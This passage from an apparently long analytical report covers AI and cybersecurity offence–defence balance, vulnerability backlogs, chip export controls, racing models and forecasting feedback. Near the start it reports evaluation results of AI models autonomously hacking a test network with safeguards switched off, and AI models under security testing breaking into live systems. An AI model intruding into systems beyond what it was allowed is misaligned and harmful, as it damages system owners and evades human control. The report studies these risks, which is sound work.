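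Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate above about 78 percent on that network. The rate against a real company could be very different. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the models a head start, and that the institute had switched off the safeguards that public users face.

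The time an attack takes would have mattered much more if the test had included a security team. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. If a team had a 5 percent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, a 42.6-hour attack would escape notice 11 percent of the time and a 15.4-hour attack 45 percent of the time. The newer model would then succeed about four times as often, although both models scored 100 percent in the test. If the team's chance were 20 percent an hour, even the faster attack would escape notice only 3 percent of the time.

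GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. A company with access to the same model could test its own network for that price and repair the weaknesses before an attacker found them. But the repairs would cost more than the test, and the company would have to decide to make them.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026 AI models undergoing security tests also got into live systems, in most cases by simple methods. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

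### What happens when both sides invest more

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the term for the amount of damage, the incentive to attack or the efficiency of each side, so two analysts can disagree about the balance while measuring different things.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their work on cybersecurity as showing that extra investment tends to help attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high.

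A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program contains 1,000 security flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of them. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not already fixed it. If defenders fix everything they find, the number of usable flaws is

1,000 × p × (1 − p)

If defenders fix every flaw they find, then as both sides get better at finding flaws, the number of unfixed flaws that attackers find rises until each side finds half of all flaws. It then falls, because defenders have missed few of the flaws that attackers could find. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, the number never falls.

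| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |
| 99% | 10 | 500 |

The optimistic result therefore requires defenders to act on what they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the same point about companies, since an attacker who invests will always gain against a defender who does not.

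The number of usable flaws can also be misleading, because an attacker may need only one. In this example, both sides would have to find 99.99 percent of the flaws before the expected number of usable ones fell to 0.1. Software that started with fewer flaws would reach that point much sooner.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found great variety in the military cases they reviewed, with some technologies, such as missiles, likely to favour the attacker as investment grows.

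### The backlog of unfixed flaws

The model above ignores the time that repairs take. To include it, count the flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed:

next week's backlog = this week's backlog + flaws found − flaws fixed

AI can raise both the rate at which new flaws appear and the rate at which defenders fix them, so the result depends on which rises faster. If defenders have a backlog of 1,000 flaws and find and fix 100 a week, oldest first, a new flaw waits 10 weeks, which is the backlog divided by the number fixed each week.

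| Effect of AI | Found each week | Fixed each week | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 weeks |
| Finding triples, fixing doubles | 300 | 200 | 6,200 | 31 weeks |
| Both triple | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 3 weeks |
| Finding triples, fixing could quadruple | 300 | 400, until the backlog is gone | 0 | almost none |

In the second row, defenders are fixing twice as many flaws as before, but the backlog has grown sixfold. A report of record numbers of fixes could describe any of the last three rows.

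A growing backlog does not by itself make software less safe, because the flaws were there before anyone found them. The total number of flaws falls with every fix and rises only when programmers write new ones. The danger is that attackers will find the same flaws. AI may also increase the number of new flaws. The developers studied by Demirer and colleagues made up to 180 percent more code changes with AI, and if each change contains as many flaws as before, they write proportionally more flaws.

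Rules for handling software flaws have also assumed that technology would stay the same. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maintainers privately and wait, typically 90 days, before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that this wait made sense when other people were unlikely to find the same flaw during that time. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw each week, the chance over 90 days is 12 percent. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10 percent, the chance is 74 percent over 90 days and 36 percent over 30 days.

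From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others. It concedes that some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, cannot be fixed that fast, and will agree on separate schedules for them. A shorter deadline protects users only if the flaw is fixed in time.

### One company's ledger

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source code. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of the ledger, eight weeks apart.

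| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Anthropic's models were adding about 1,500 security findings a week, while the number marked fixed rose by about two a week. In the November figures covered by *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), 4,866 flaws had reached maintainers but had not been marked fixed.

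These numbers exaggerate the failure to fix flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had replied to the report. The same count had been 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. It therefore rose by about 26 a week, some 14 times the rate implied by the ledger's own label. The ledger also omits flaws that large companies find and repair in their own products. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the harsh tone of VulnCheck's review.

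On either measure, far more flaws have been found than fixed. The main bottleneck is that people have to check findings before they go to maintainers, so Anthropic had reported only about 5,100 of its roughly 38,000. In October it began sending unchecked reports to some projects that asked for them, which moves the checking to the maintainers.

Maintainers don't always agree that a finding matters. Garrity compared ratings for the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. Putting all 38,000 findings into the backlog model would therefore overstate the danger. The rise in duplicates means that other researchers are finding the same flaws and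 may get them fixed, but attackers could be finding them too.

Large vendors have moved faster. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. A small volunteer project can't increase its patching that much, though AI can help it write patches.

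### Recorded flaws and exploited flaws

By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded software flaws for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The total for 2025 was 48,150, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Forecasters had not expected such a large increase. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year update in which one group raised its forecast for the whole year to about 66,000.

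According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a stable share of these flaws, about 1.4 percent. If that share stays constant while the number of flaws doubles, the number exploited doubles too. At 1.4 percent, attackers would exploit about 670 of 48,150 recorded flaws, and about 1,400 of 100,222.

However, newly exploited flaws as a share of recorded flaws fell from about 1.8 to 1.4 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that recorded flaws rose by 45 percent over this period, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10 percent, to 495. Exploited flaws grew by about 0.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in recorded flaws, whereas a constant share would have required them to grow by 1 percent.

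If the share did stay at 1.4 percent through mid-November, attackers must have begun exploiting about 900 more flaws in four and a half months, or 200 a month, compared with 83 a month in the first half of the year. Exploitation would then have accelerated sharply even though the percentage was stable. If exploitation instead kept growing much more slowly than discovery, the share should have fallen below 1.4 percent.

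Garrity warns that it is too early to know, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it is published. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as in comparable periods of the two previous years. But the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Of the 1,061 flaws discovered by AI, 14 were exploited, a rate no higher than for other flaws.

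Google's threat analysts use a narrower definition and find a larger increase. Greig's *Google* (2026), a news report on their study, gives 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, up two-thirds from about 11. The analysts attribute the rise mainly to attackers making faster use of flaws that vendors had already announced and patched. Publishing a fix can increase the danger to anyone who has not installed it, and the backlog that matters most to users is the fixes they have yet to install.

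None of these figures measures harm directly. One flaw in a program that runs on a million computers can do more damage than a hundred flaws in obscure software, and attackers often break into systems without exploiting a software flaw.

Reports from the NCSC suggest that attacks increased later than discoveries of software vulnerabilities. In September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency does not say how much total attacks rose, and some criminals may have added AI to attacks they would have made anyway. It found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that basic security practices could have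 prevented nearly all of them.

### Proofs instead of patches

Defenders can also try to remove whole classes of flaws before anyone finds them. In formal verification, a programmer states a property precisely, such as "this program never reads memory it isn't allowed to access", and writes a proof that it holds for every permitted input. A computer then checks the proof. In the earlier example, this reduces the number of flaws below 1,000, so defenders have fewer to find and fix before attackers use them.

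Formal verification used to be too expensive for almost all software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. A forecaster who assumed that AI would improve attacks but not lower the cost of proofs would have missed this defence. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal-methods company Galois, argues that security may no longer have to depend on racing to patch the next flaw.

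The proofs cover much less than the phrase "verified software" suggests. One of Anthropic's examples proves that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, other properties or programs other developers build with the library. Attackers can also target the unverified parts of a system, so proving half of it secure may reduce successful attacks by much less than half.

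*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, and with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. These plans matter because a proof doesn't protect anyone still running the old code. The paper also recommends measures that work sooner and on larger programs, particularly for organisations with few resources.

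### Time to adapt

The policy analyst Helen Toner calls the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that using these buffers well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all.

A buffer fully protects only defenders who can respond within it. Suppose a capability becomes widely available eight months after its first demonstration. A cloud provider that updates its systems within a week has plenty of time. A hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment is exposed for 16 months, even if it starts on the day of the demonstration.

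Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", also favour resilience over nonproliferation. They argue that society should put defences where attacks take effect, because no developer can ensure that every model refuses every harmful request. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes how limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. This was at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas anyone can copy a model's files once they are public. Training a frontier model, however, still takes a great many chips.

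Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development. Slowing the spread of a capability gives defenders more time to adapt. But restrictions can also keep a strong model from the defenders who need it, so the net effect of restrictions depends on who gets access and when.

### Why biology is different

A software maker can copy a finished patch to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and reach people one at a time. Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, so an AI that cut the design time to zero would have saved only a few days. The first authorisations for mass use came in December, and many countries waited much longer for supplies.

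Delay also does more damage when harm spreads by itself. If infections double every week, responding ten weeks later means dealing with about a thousand times as many cases.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that even a very capable AI model might not find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Having the better model helps a defender find software flaws first, but it may offer no protection in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

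Openness also has different effects in software and biology. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers can fix the ones they learn about. Armies, by contrast, don't publish the locations of their land mines, because they have little to learn from outsiders. Biology is often closer to the land mine case, because people can't fix a weakness in the human body within 30 days of learning about it.

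Biological attackers also face obstacles. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and they may infect themselves. A forecast that derives expected deaths from an AI's score on a biology test omits these obstacles, just as a forecast that assumes a quick vaccine omits manufacturing. Defences such as better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and routine sewage testing for new infections work against many diseases and can be prepared before a particular one appears. Governments can put these in place during a buffer, but only if they pay for them before an outbreak.

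### Defences that nobody builds

The reply that "defenders will have AI too" is as incomplete as the forecast it answers, because it assumes that defenders can use AI as freely as attackers do. Martin describes reasons to doubt this that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, gave in September 2026. Attackers get a clear signal when an attack works, which suits automated tools, while defenders often can't tell whether a change has prevented anything. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a faulty patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each risky change. Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's view that "all defensive problems are political problems."

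In the backlog model, Chismon's argument means that AI raises the rate of finding weaknesses before it raises the rate of fixing them. This could change. The NCSC is building a system of AI agents to find and repair weaknesses in government networks, but it warns organisations not to wait for such tools.

Defenders can be shorter of money and clear responsibility than of technology. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment. A company that spends less on security keeps the savings but shares the losses with its customers, suppliers and anyone else whose data it holds, much as the automating firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model share the loss of demand. Open-source software has a similar problem, because thousands of companies may depend on one library without any of them paying the volunteer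 who maintains it.

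## Policies judged as if nobody reacted to them

Governments can pay for defences that companies neglect, or restrict the chips, models and companies that create a danger. People who argue for or against such policies often estimate only the direct effect. But companies look for ways around a restriction, rivals and foreign governments change their plans, and regulators then respond to these changes.

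### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The direct effect is that Chinese companies don't get chips they would otherwise have bought. CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so blocking such a sale would deprive China of roughly three million H100-equivalents.

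Smuggling replaces some of the chips that China loses to US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By its central estimates, the annual amount tripled from 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because tighter US rules made smuggling more profitable. The number of smuggled chips rose by only two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models.

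Chinese production also replaces some of the chips blocked by export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The chip controls bring Huawei customers, but separate controls on memory and chip-making machines limit how many chips it can make for them. About a third of the 1.5 million chips it will make this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

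If Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, its 2026 output and a year of smuggling at the 2025 rate would replace 1.4 million of the three million H100-equivalents, or 45 percent. At the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling in 2025, they would replace 72 percent. On these figures, the controls reduce China's supply of AI chips by much less than the direct effect suggests, but still by a large amount.

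That sum leaves out other Chinese chip makers and the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, which US rules generally allowed. In November 2026 the US agency that runs export controls responded with a rule against remote access through third countries (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies from data centres abroad, and for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A forecast that assumed renting would continue as before was out of date within weeks.

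Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of the gap that remains between Chinese sites and the largest one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put its capacity at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, so Horinger is about 27 months behind. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but that will be less than 3 percent of the largest site's capacity if the doubling continues at the same pace.

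The 7 percent figure doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because nobody knows what Huawei would have built without them. Horinger is also only part of China's AI capacity. China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, against 72 percent for the United States. Tom's Hardware relays a report, from one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Foreign suppliers contributed to Horinger's own capacity. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, one of the chips that Epoch AI thinks Huawei uses there, found processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korean companies.

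### What Beijing would do without the controls

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry, and that selling American chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. This argument treats Beijing's policy as fixed. IFP, a Washington think tank, expects China to reserve part of its market for Huawei whatever the United States sells. There is evidence for this. When Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. Tom's Hardware reports that H200s ordered by Chinese customers must stay in China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, so few sales satisfy both rules. CFR's warning about three million H200s has the same weakness, because it assumes that Beijing would let them in. But Beijing adopted its present policy after years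 of American controls, so its current behaviour doesn't show what it would have done without them.

Subsidies take longer to work than smuggling, because even well-funded Chinese companies need time to learn to make machines that none of them can make yet. But American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* describes producing chip-making equipment domestically as Beijing's top industrial priority, and the results may come after most forecasts end. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. It still expects Huawei to fall well short of Nvidia through 2030, because Nvidia's chips are improving too.

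*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that export controls create lasting gaps. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly trained on a few thousand weaker chips by using them more efficiently. This response doesn't close the gap by itself, because American developers can copy a published method and run it on more chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that studies of chip substitution miss another response, China's growing emphasis on open models. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, because China and the United States both had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls escalated.

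### Leakage from a pause in one country

Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that moves to places where the restriction doesn't apply. Suppose a country bans large training runs and 100 units of training stop there. If 40 units reappear abroad, leakage is 40 percent and the world total falls by 60 units. If each foreign unit is twice as dangerous, perhaps because developers there are less careful, those 40 units carry as much risk as 80 did at home, so the ban removes only a fifth of the risk. If each is more than 2.5 times as dangerous, the ban increases total risk.

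Training can move because companies or researchers do, but it can also leak through the price of chips. When developers in one country buy fewer chips, the price falls, so makers produce fewer and foreigners buy more. For a small cut in purchases,

leakage = w × D / (S + w × D)

where S and D are the elasticities of supply and demand, and w is the share of all chips that go to other countries. Take the values from the chip market described earlier, 0.5 for supply and 1 for demand. A small country that buys almost none of the world's chips would see 67 percent of its cut leak abroad. For the United States, with w at 28 percent, the figure is 36 percent. If every American buyer withdrew, the price would fall much further and leakage would reach about 52 percent. A real pause would leak less through this channel if companies kept buying chips to serve customers, or if export controls kept the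 surplus away from foreign buyers. Someone who assesses a pause and export controls separately will miss that each changes the effect of the other.

Foreigners can also respond by doing less. If the ban in the first example persuades another country to stop 70 units, the world total falls by 100 − 40 + 70 = 130 units, more than the 100 units the ban stops directly. Leakage is then minus 30 percent. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, persuaded countries to join partly by restricting trade in those chemicals between members and non-members.

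A pause by the leader can slow followers even without an agreement, because they learn from its work. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that is six months behind. Gan assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This implies that the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. Gan also finds that a domestic rule can raise global risk while lowering risk at home. A cap on monthly risk slows the leader most near the end, when systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up then.

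If both countries pause, each has to be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme would need less time to reach the frontier. A government that tests verification only on the day of signing ignores this growth. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to under 6 after two years, and cooperation stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends that period to 32 months, while doubling them rules out cooperation from the start.

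### Safer systems and faster racing

Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safety measure has made them less dangerous. Economists often call it the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by James Hedlund, who found that it occurs in some settings and not in others. It depends on whether people notice the measure, how much they think it helps, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and whether they can. AI companies meet all four conditions, since they follow safety research, compete for customers and choose their own speed. But nearly all the evidence on risk compensation concerns personal injury and health.

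Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the benefit of better safety research is lost when laboratories respond by speeding up. The model has three competing laboratories and starts from a hypothetical 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept to the same speed, the chance would fall to 63 percent. But the laboratories raise the share of their compute that goes to making AI more capable from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Larger improvements in safety research lose between a quarter and a third of their benefit in the same way.

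Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simpler model in which the reaction can be much stronger. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between the teams.

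Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is that the team would have won anyway one time in n, and its AI is now riskier by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. Safety is lower when there are more teams, when they dislike each other more, and when skill matters less compared with cutting corners.

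Information changes the result. With μ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Teams that know they are weak cut safety to compensate, and a leader also cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. The order of the last two columns can reverse. For example, with two teams, enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if all capabilities are public.

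*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this mechanism. In a laboratory game, falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. This matters for proposals like the one in *The Closing Window* (2026) for the United States and China to tell each other about their data centres and AI capabilities. Sharing this information helps to verify an agreement, but in the racing model it increases the danger if no agreement follows.

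Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a safety breakthrough, but one is easy to add. Suppose a new technique halves the chance of disaster at every level of s. If the teams' choices stayed fixed, the 20 percent risk in the last row would fall to 10 percent. But each precaution now prevents half as much harm, and winning is worth more because the winner's AI is more likely to work. With no information about capabilities, all five teams abandon all precautions, and the risk rises to 50 percent. The jump is this large because the model is linear, which means a small change in incentives can move teams from one extreme to the other.

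Firms' reactions also depend on how safety improves, so a forecaster who knows only that it has improved can't predict them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms facing a chance of disaster that grows as their systems move beyond what safety research can handle. If exceeding that limit becomes less dangerous, the firms are more inclined to race. But if safety research raises the limit faster, they are more inclined to pace themselves, since a firm that waits can soon advance safely.

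### "Someone else will do it anyway"

People often defend work on a dangerous technology by saying that if they stopped, someone else would do it. This assumes complete replacement, or leakage of 100 percent. Consider an engineer who turns down a job building such systems. The employer has to offer slightly more to attract another, and at the higher wage it hires slightly fewer people. The share of the lost work that others replace is

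replacement = S / (S + D)

where S is now the elasticity of the supply of engineers and D the elasticity of employers' demand. If both are 1, others replace half of the work. If the skill is rare and S is 0.25, they replace a fifth. Replacement is complete only if employers will pay any wage or if equally good engineers are available in unlimited numbers at the current one.

For a whole company, rivals' reactions matter more than wages. In Gan's model of three laboratories, one cuts the share of compute it spends on capability research almost to zero. The replaceability argument implies that the chance of catastrophe would stay at 75 percent. If the rivals kept their own shares at 50 percent, it would fall to about 61 percent, because one source of danger has gone. In the model, they cut their shares to 35 percent because they have less to gain from hurrying, and the chance falls to 57 percent.

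One company's restraint still achieves only 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. If the prize for winning were smaller, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up. Gan also assumes that each company keeps its own chips. During a shortage, a company that stopped buying chips would leave more for the others, so rivals could offset more of its restraint than the model implies.

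Stopping work can make a difference even if another company does all of it instead. If that company would reach the same result six months later, stopping delays the result by six months, which may be enough time to fix a known weakness. The effect also depends on whether the other company is more or less careful.

The argument fails differently when everyone uses it. Each of three companies may be right that withdrawing alone would achieve little, even though a joint limit would achieve a lot. Similarly, a government may drop its safety rules to gain a lead, assuming that rivals will keep theirs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such leads are unlikely to last and that racing without safeguards weakens national security.

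### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect the policy to be. He mainly criticised the use of past data in which higher inflation had often come with lower unemployment. If a government tried to exploit this relation by keeping inflation high, workers and firms would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the gain in jobs would disappear.

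Chip smuggling is a recent example. In late 2023, analysts at CNAS found that relatively few chips were reaching China illegally, but they predicted that smuggling would grow. The stricter rules of 2025 made smuggling worth organising on a large scale, so a forecast based on the 2023 level would have been far too low. Similarly, a legal limit on chip performance gives manufacturers a reason to design the best chip it allows, as Nvidia did with the H20. Past data may therefore understate how useful chips below the limit will be to AI developers.

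Lucas's remedy was to derive people's behaviour from their aims and constraints, which a new policy is less likely to change. The racing models do this, but they are still open to his criticism because the numbers they hold fixed may also depend on policy. For example, Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model's laboratories would spend half their compute on research, but a law that limited speed might also change how much customers reward the first to arrive.

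### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can itself cause a reaction. Suppose an attack has a 60 percent chance of succeeding if nobody prepares, and every 10 points in the published forecast prompts enough preparation to lower that chance by 5 points. Then

actual chance = 60 − 0.5 × published forecast

If an expert publishes 60 percent, the actual chance falls to 30 percent. The forecast is self-defeating, and the expert looks alarmist even though 60 percent would have been right if nobody had listened. A forecast of 40 percent is the only one that stays accurate after people read it, because the actual chance is then also 40 percent. But it prompts less preparation than a forecast of 60 percent, so an expert may have to choose between being accurate and being useful.

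A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about what it predicts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many Americans believe the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence, although China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were. If the United States speeds up because of that belief and China speeds up in response, the belief becomes true. More than one forecast can be accurate when forecasts affect behavior in this way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes at intermediate levels of danger, so what each firm expects the other to do can determine which one occurs.

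To be scored fairly, a forecast should state its conditions. An expert might give a 60 percent chance of a successful attack if companies do nothing and 20 percent if most of them install a particular fix. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If most companies install the fix and no attack succeeds, the expert scores 0.04 on the second forecast, and the first doesn't count. Scoring the first would give 0.36 and penalize the expert because companies acted on the warning. Epoch AI's projection that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 is also conditional, since it applies only if Huawei uses no foreign memory.

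A good score on such forecasts doesn't prove that the fix worked. Companies tend to act when they are already in danger, so attacks may be more common among those that installed it even if it helps. Comparing similar companies that did and didn't install it gives better evidence, particularly if the order in which they received it was random. Forecasters can also record some predictions and keep them secret until the outcome is known, so that they can't affect it.

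An expert who warns of a disaster has to name the fix that would prevent it, and how many companies must install that fix, before the outcome is known. Otherwise the expert can explain away any failed prediction of disaster by saying that people listened to the warning.

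## How integrated assessment models of AI work

When people react to a policy or a forecast, they change the situation they were reacting to. An analyst who works out the effects one at a time therefore has to keep revising earlier answers. An integrated assessment model combines a model of a technical or physical system with a model of the economy and solves the two together. Economists first built such models for climate change, and Epoch AI has used the same approach for AI.

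### The climate template

DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, dates from about 1990 and is mainly the work of the economist William Nordhaus. Governments use it to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version. Its central loop has four steps:

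1. Labour, capital and technology produce output.
2. Output causes emissions, equal to output × carbon intensity × (1 − the share of emissions that people prevent).
3. Emissions build up in the atmosphere and, after a delay, warm the planet.
4. Warming of T degrees above pre-industrial temperatures reduces output by about 3.1% × (T/3)².

The loss is therefore 3.1 percent of output at 3 °C and 7 percent at 4.5 °C. If a new technology raises output by 10 percent and the extra emissions raise warming from 3 to 3.3 °C, damage rises from 3.1 to about 3.8 percent of output. This feedback slightly reduces the gain, leaving the economy 9.3 percent larger instead of 10 percent.

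In DICE, society also chooses how to divide its output between consumption, investment in capital and preventing emissions. Preventing all emissions would have cost 11 percent of world output in 2020, and Barrage and Nordhaus expect the cost to fall to 2.7 percent by 2100. The model searches for the division that gives people the greatest welfare over time, so it calculates saving, emissions and temperature together.

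### From investment to compute

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, applies this template to AI. Its three modules form a feedback loop. Investment buys compute and better algorithms, which raise the share of tasks that AI can do. This automation raises output, which pays for more investment. The loop strengthens growth, whereas the one in climate models dampens it.

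The first module tracks effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips:

effective compute = chip capacity × software efficiency

About 30 percent of chip capacity wears out each year. Software efficiency improves with spending on research, but each improvement makes the next one harder:

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × (research spending)^0.14 / (software efficiency)^0.32

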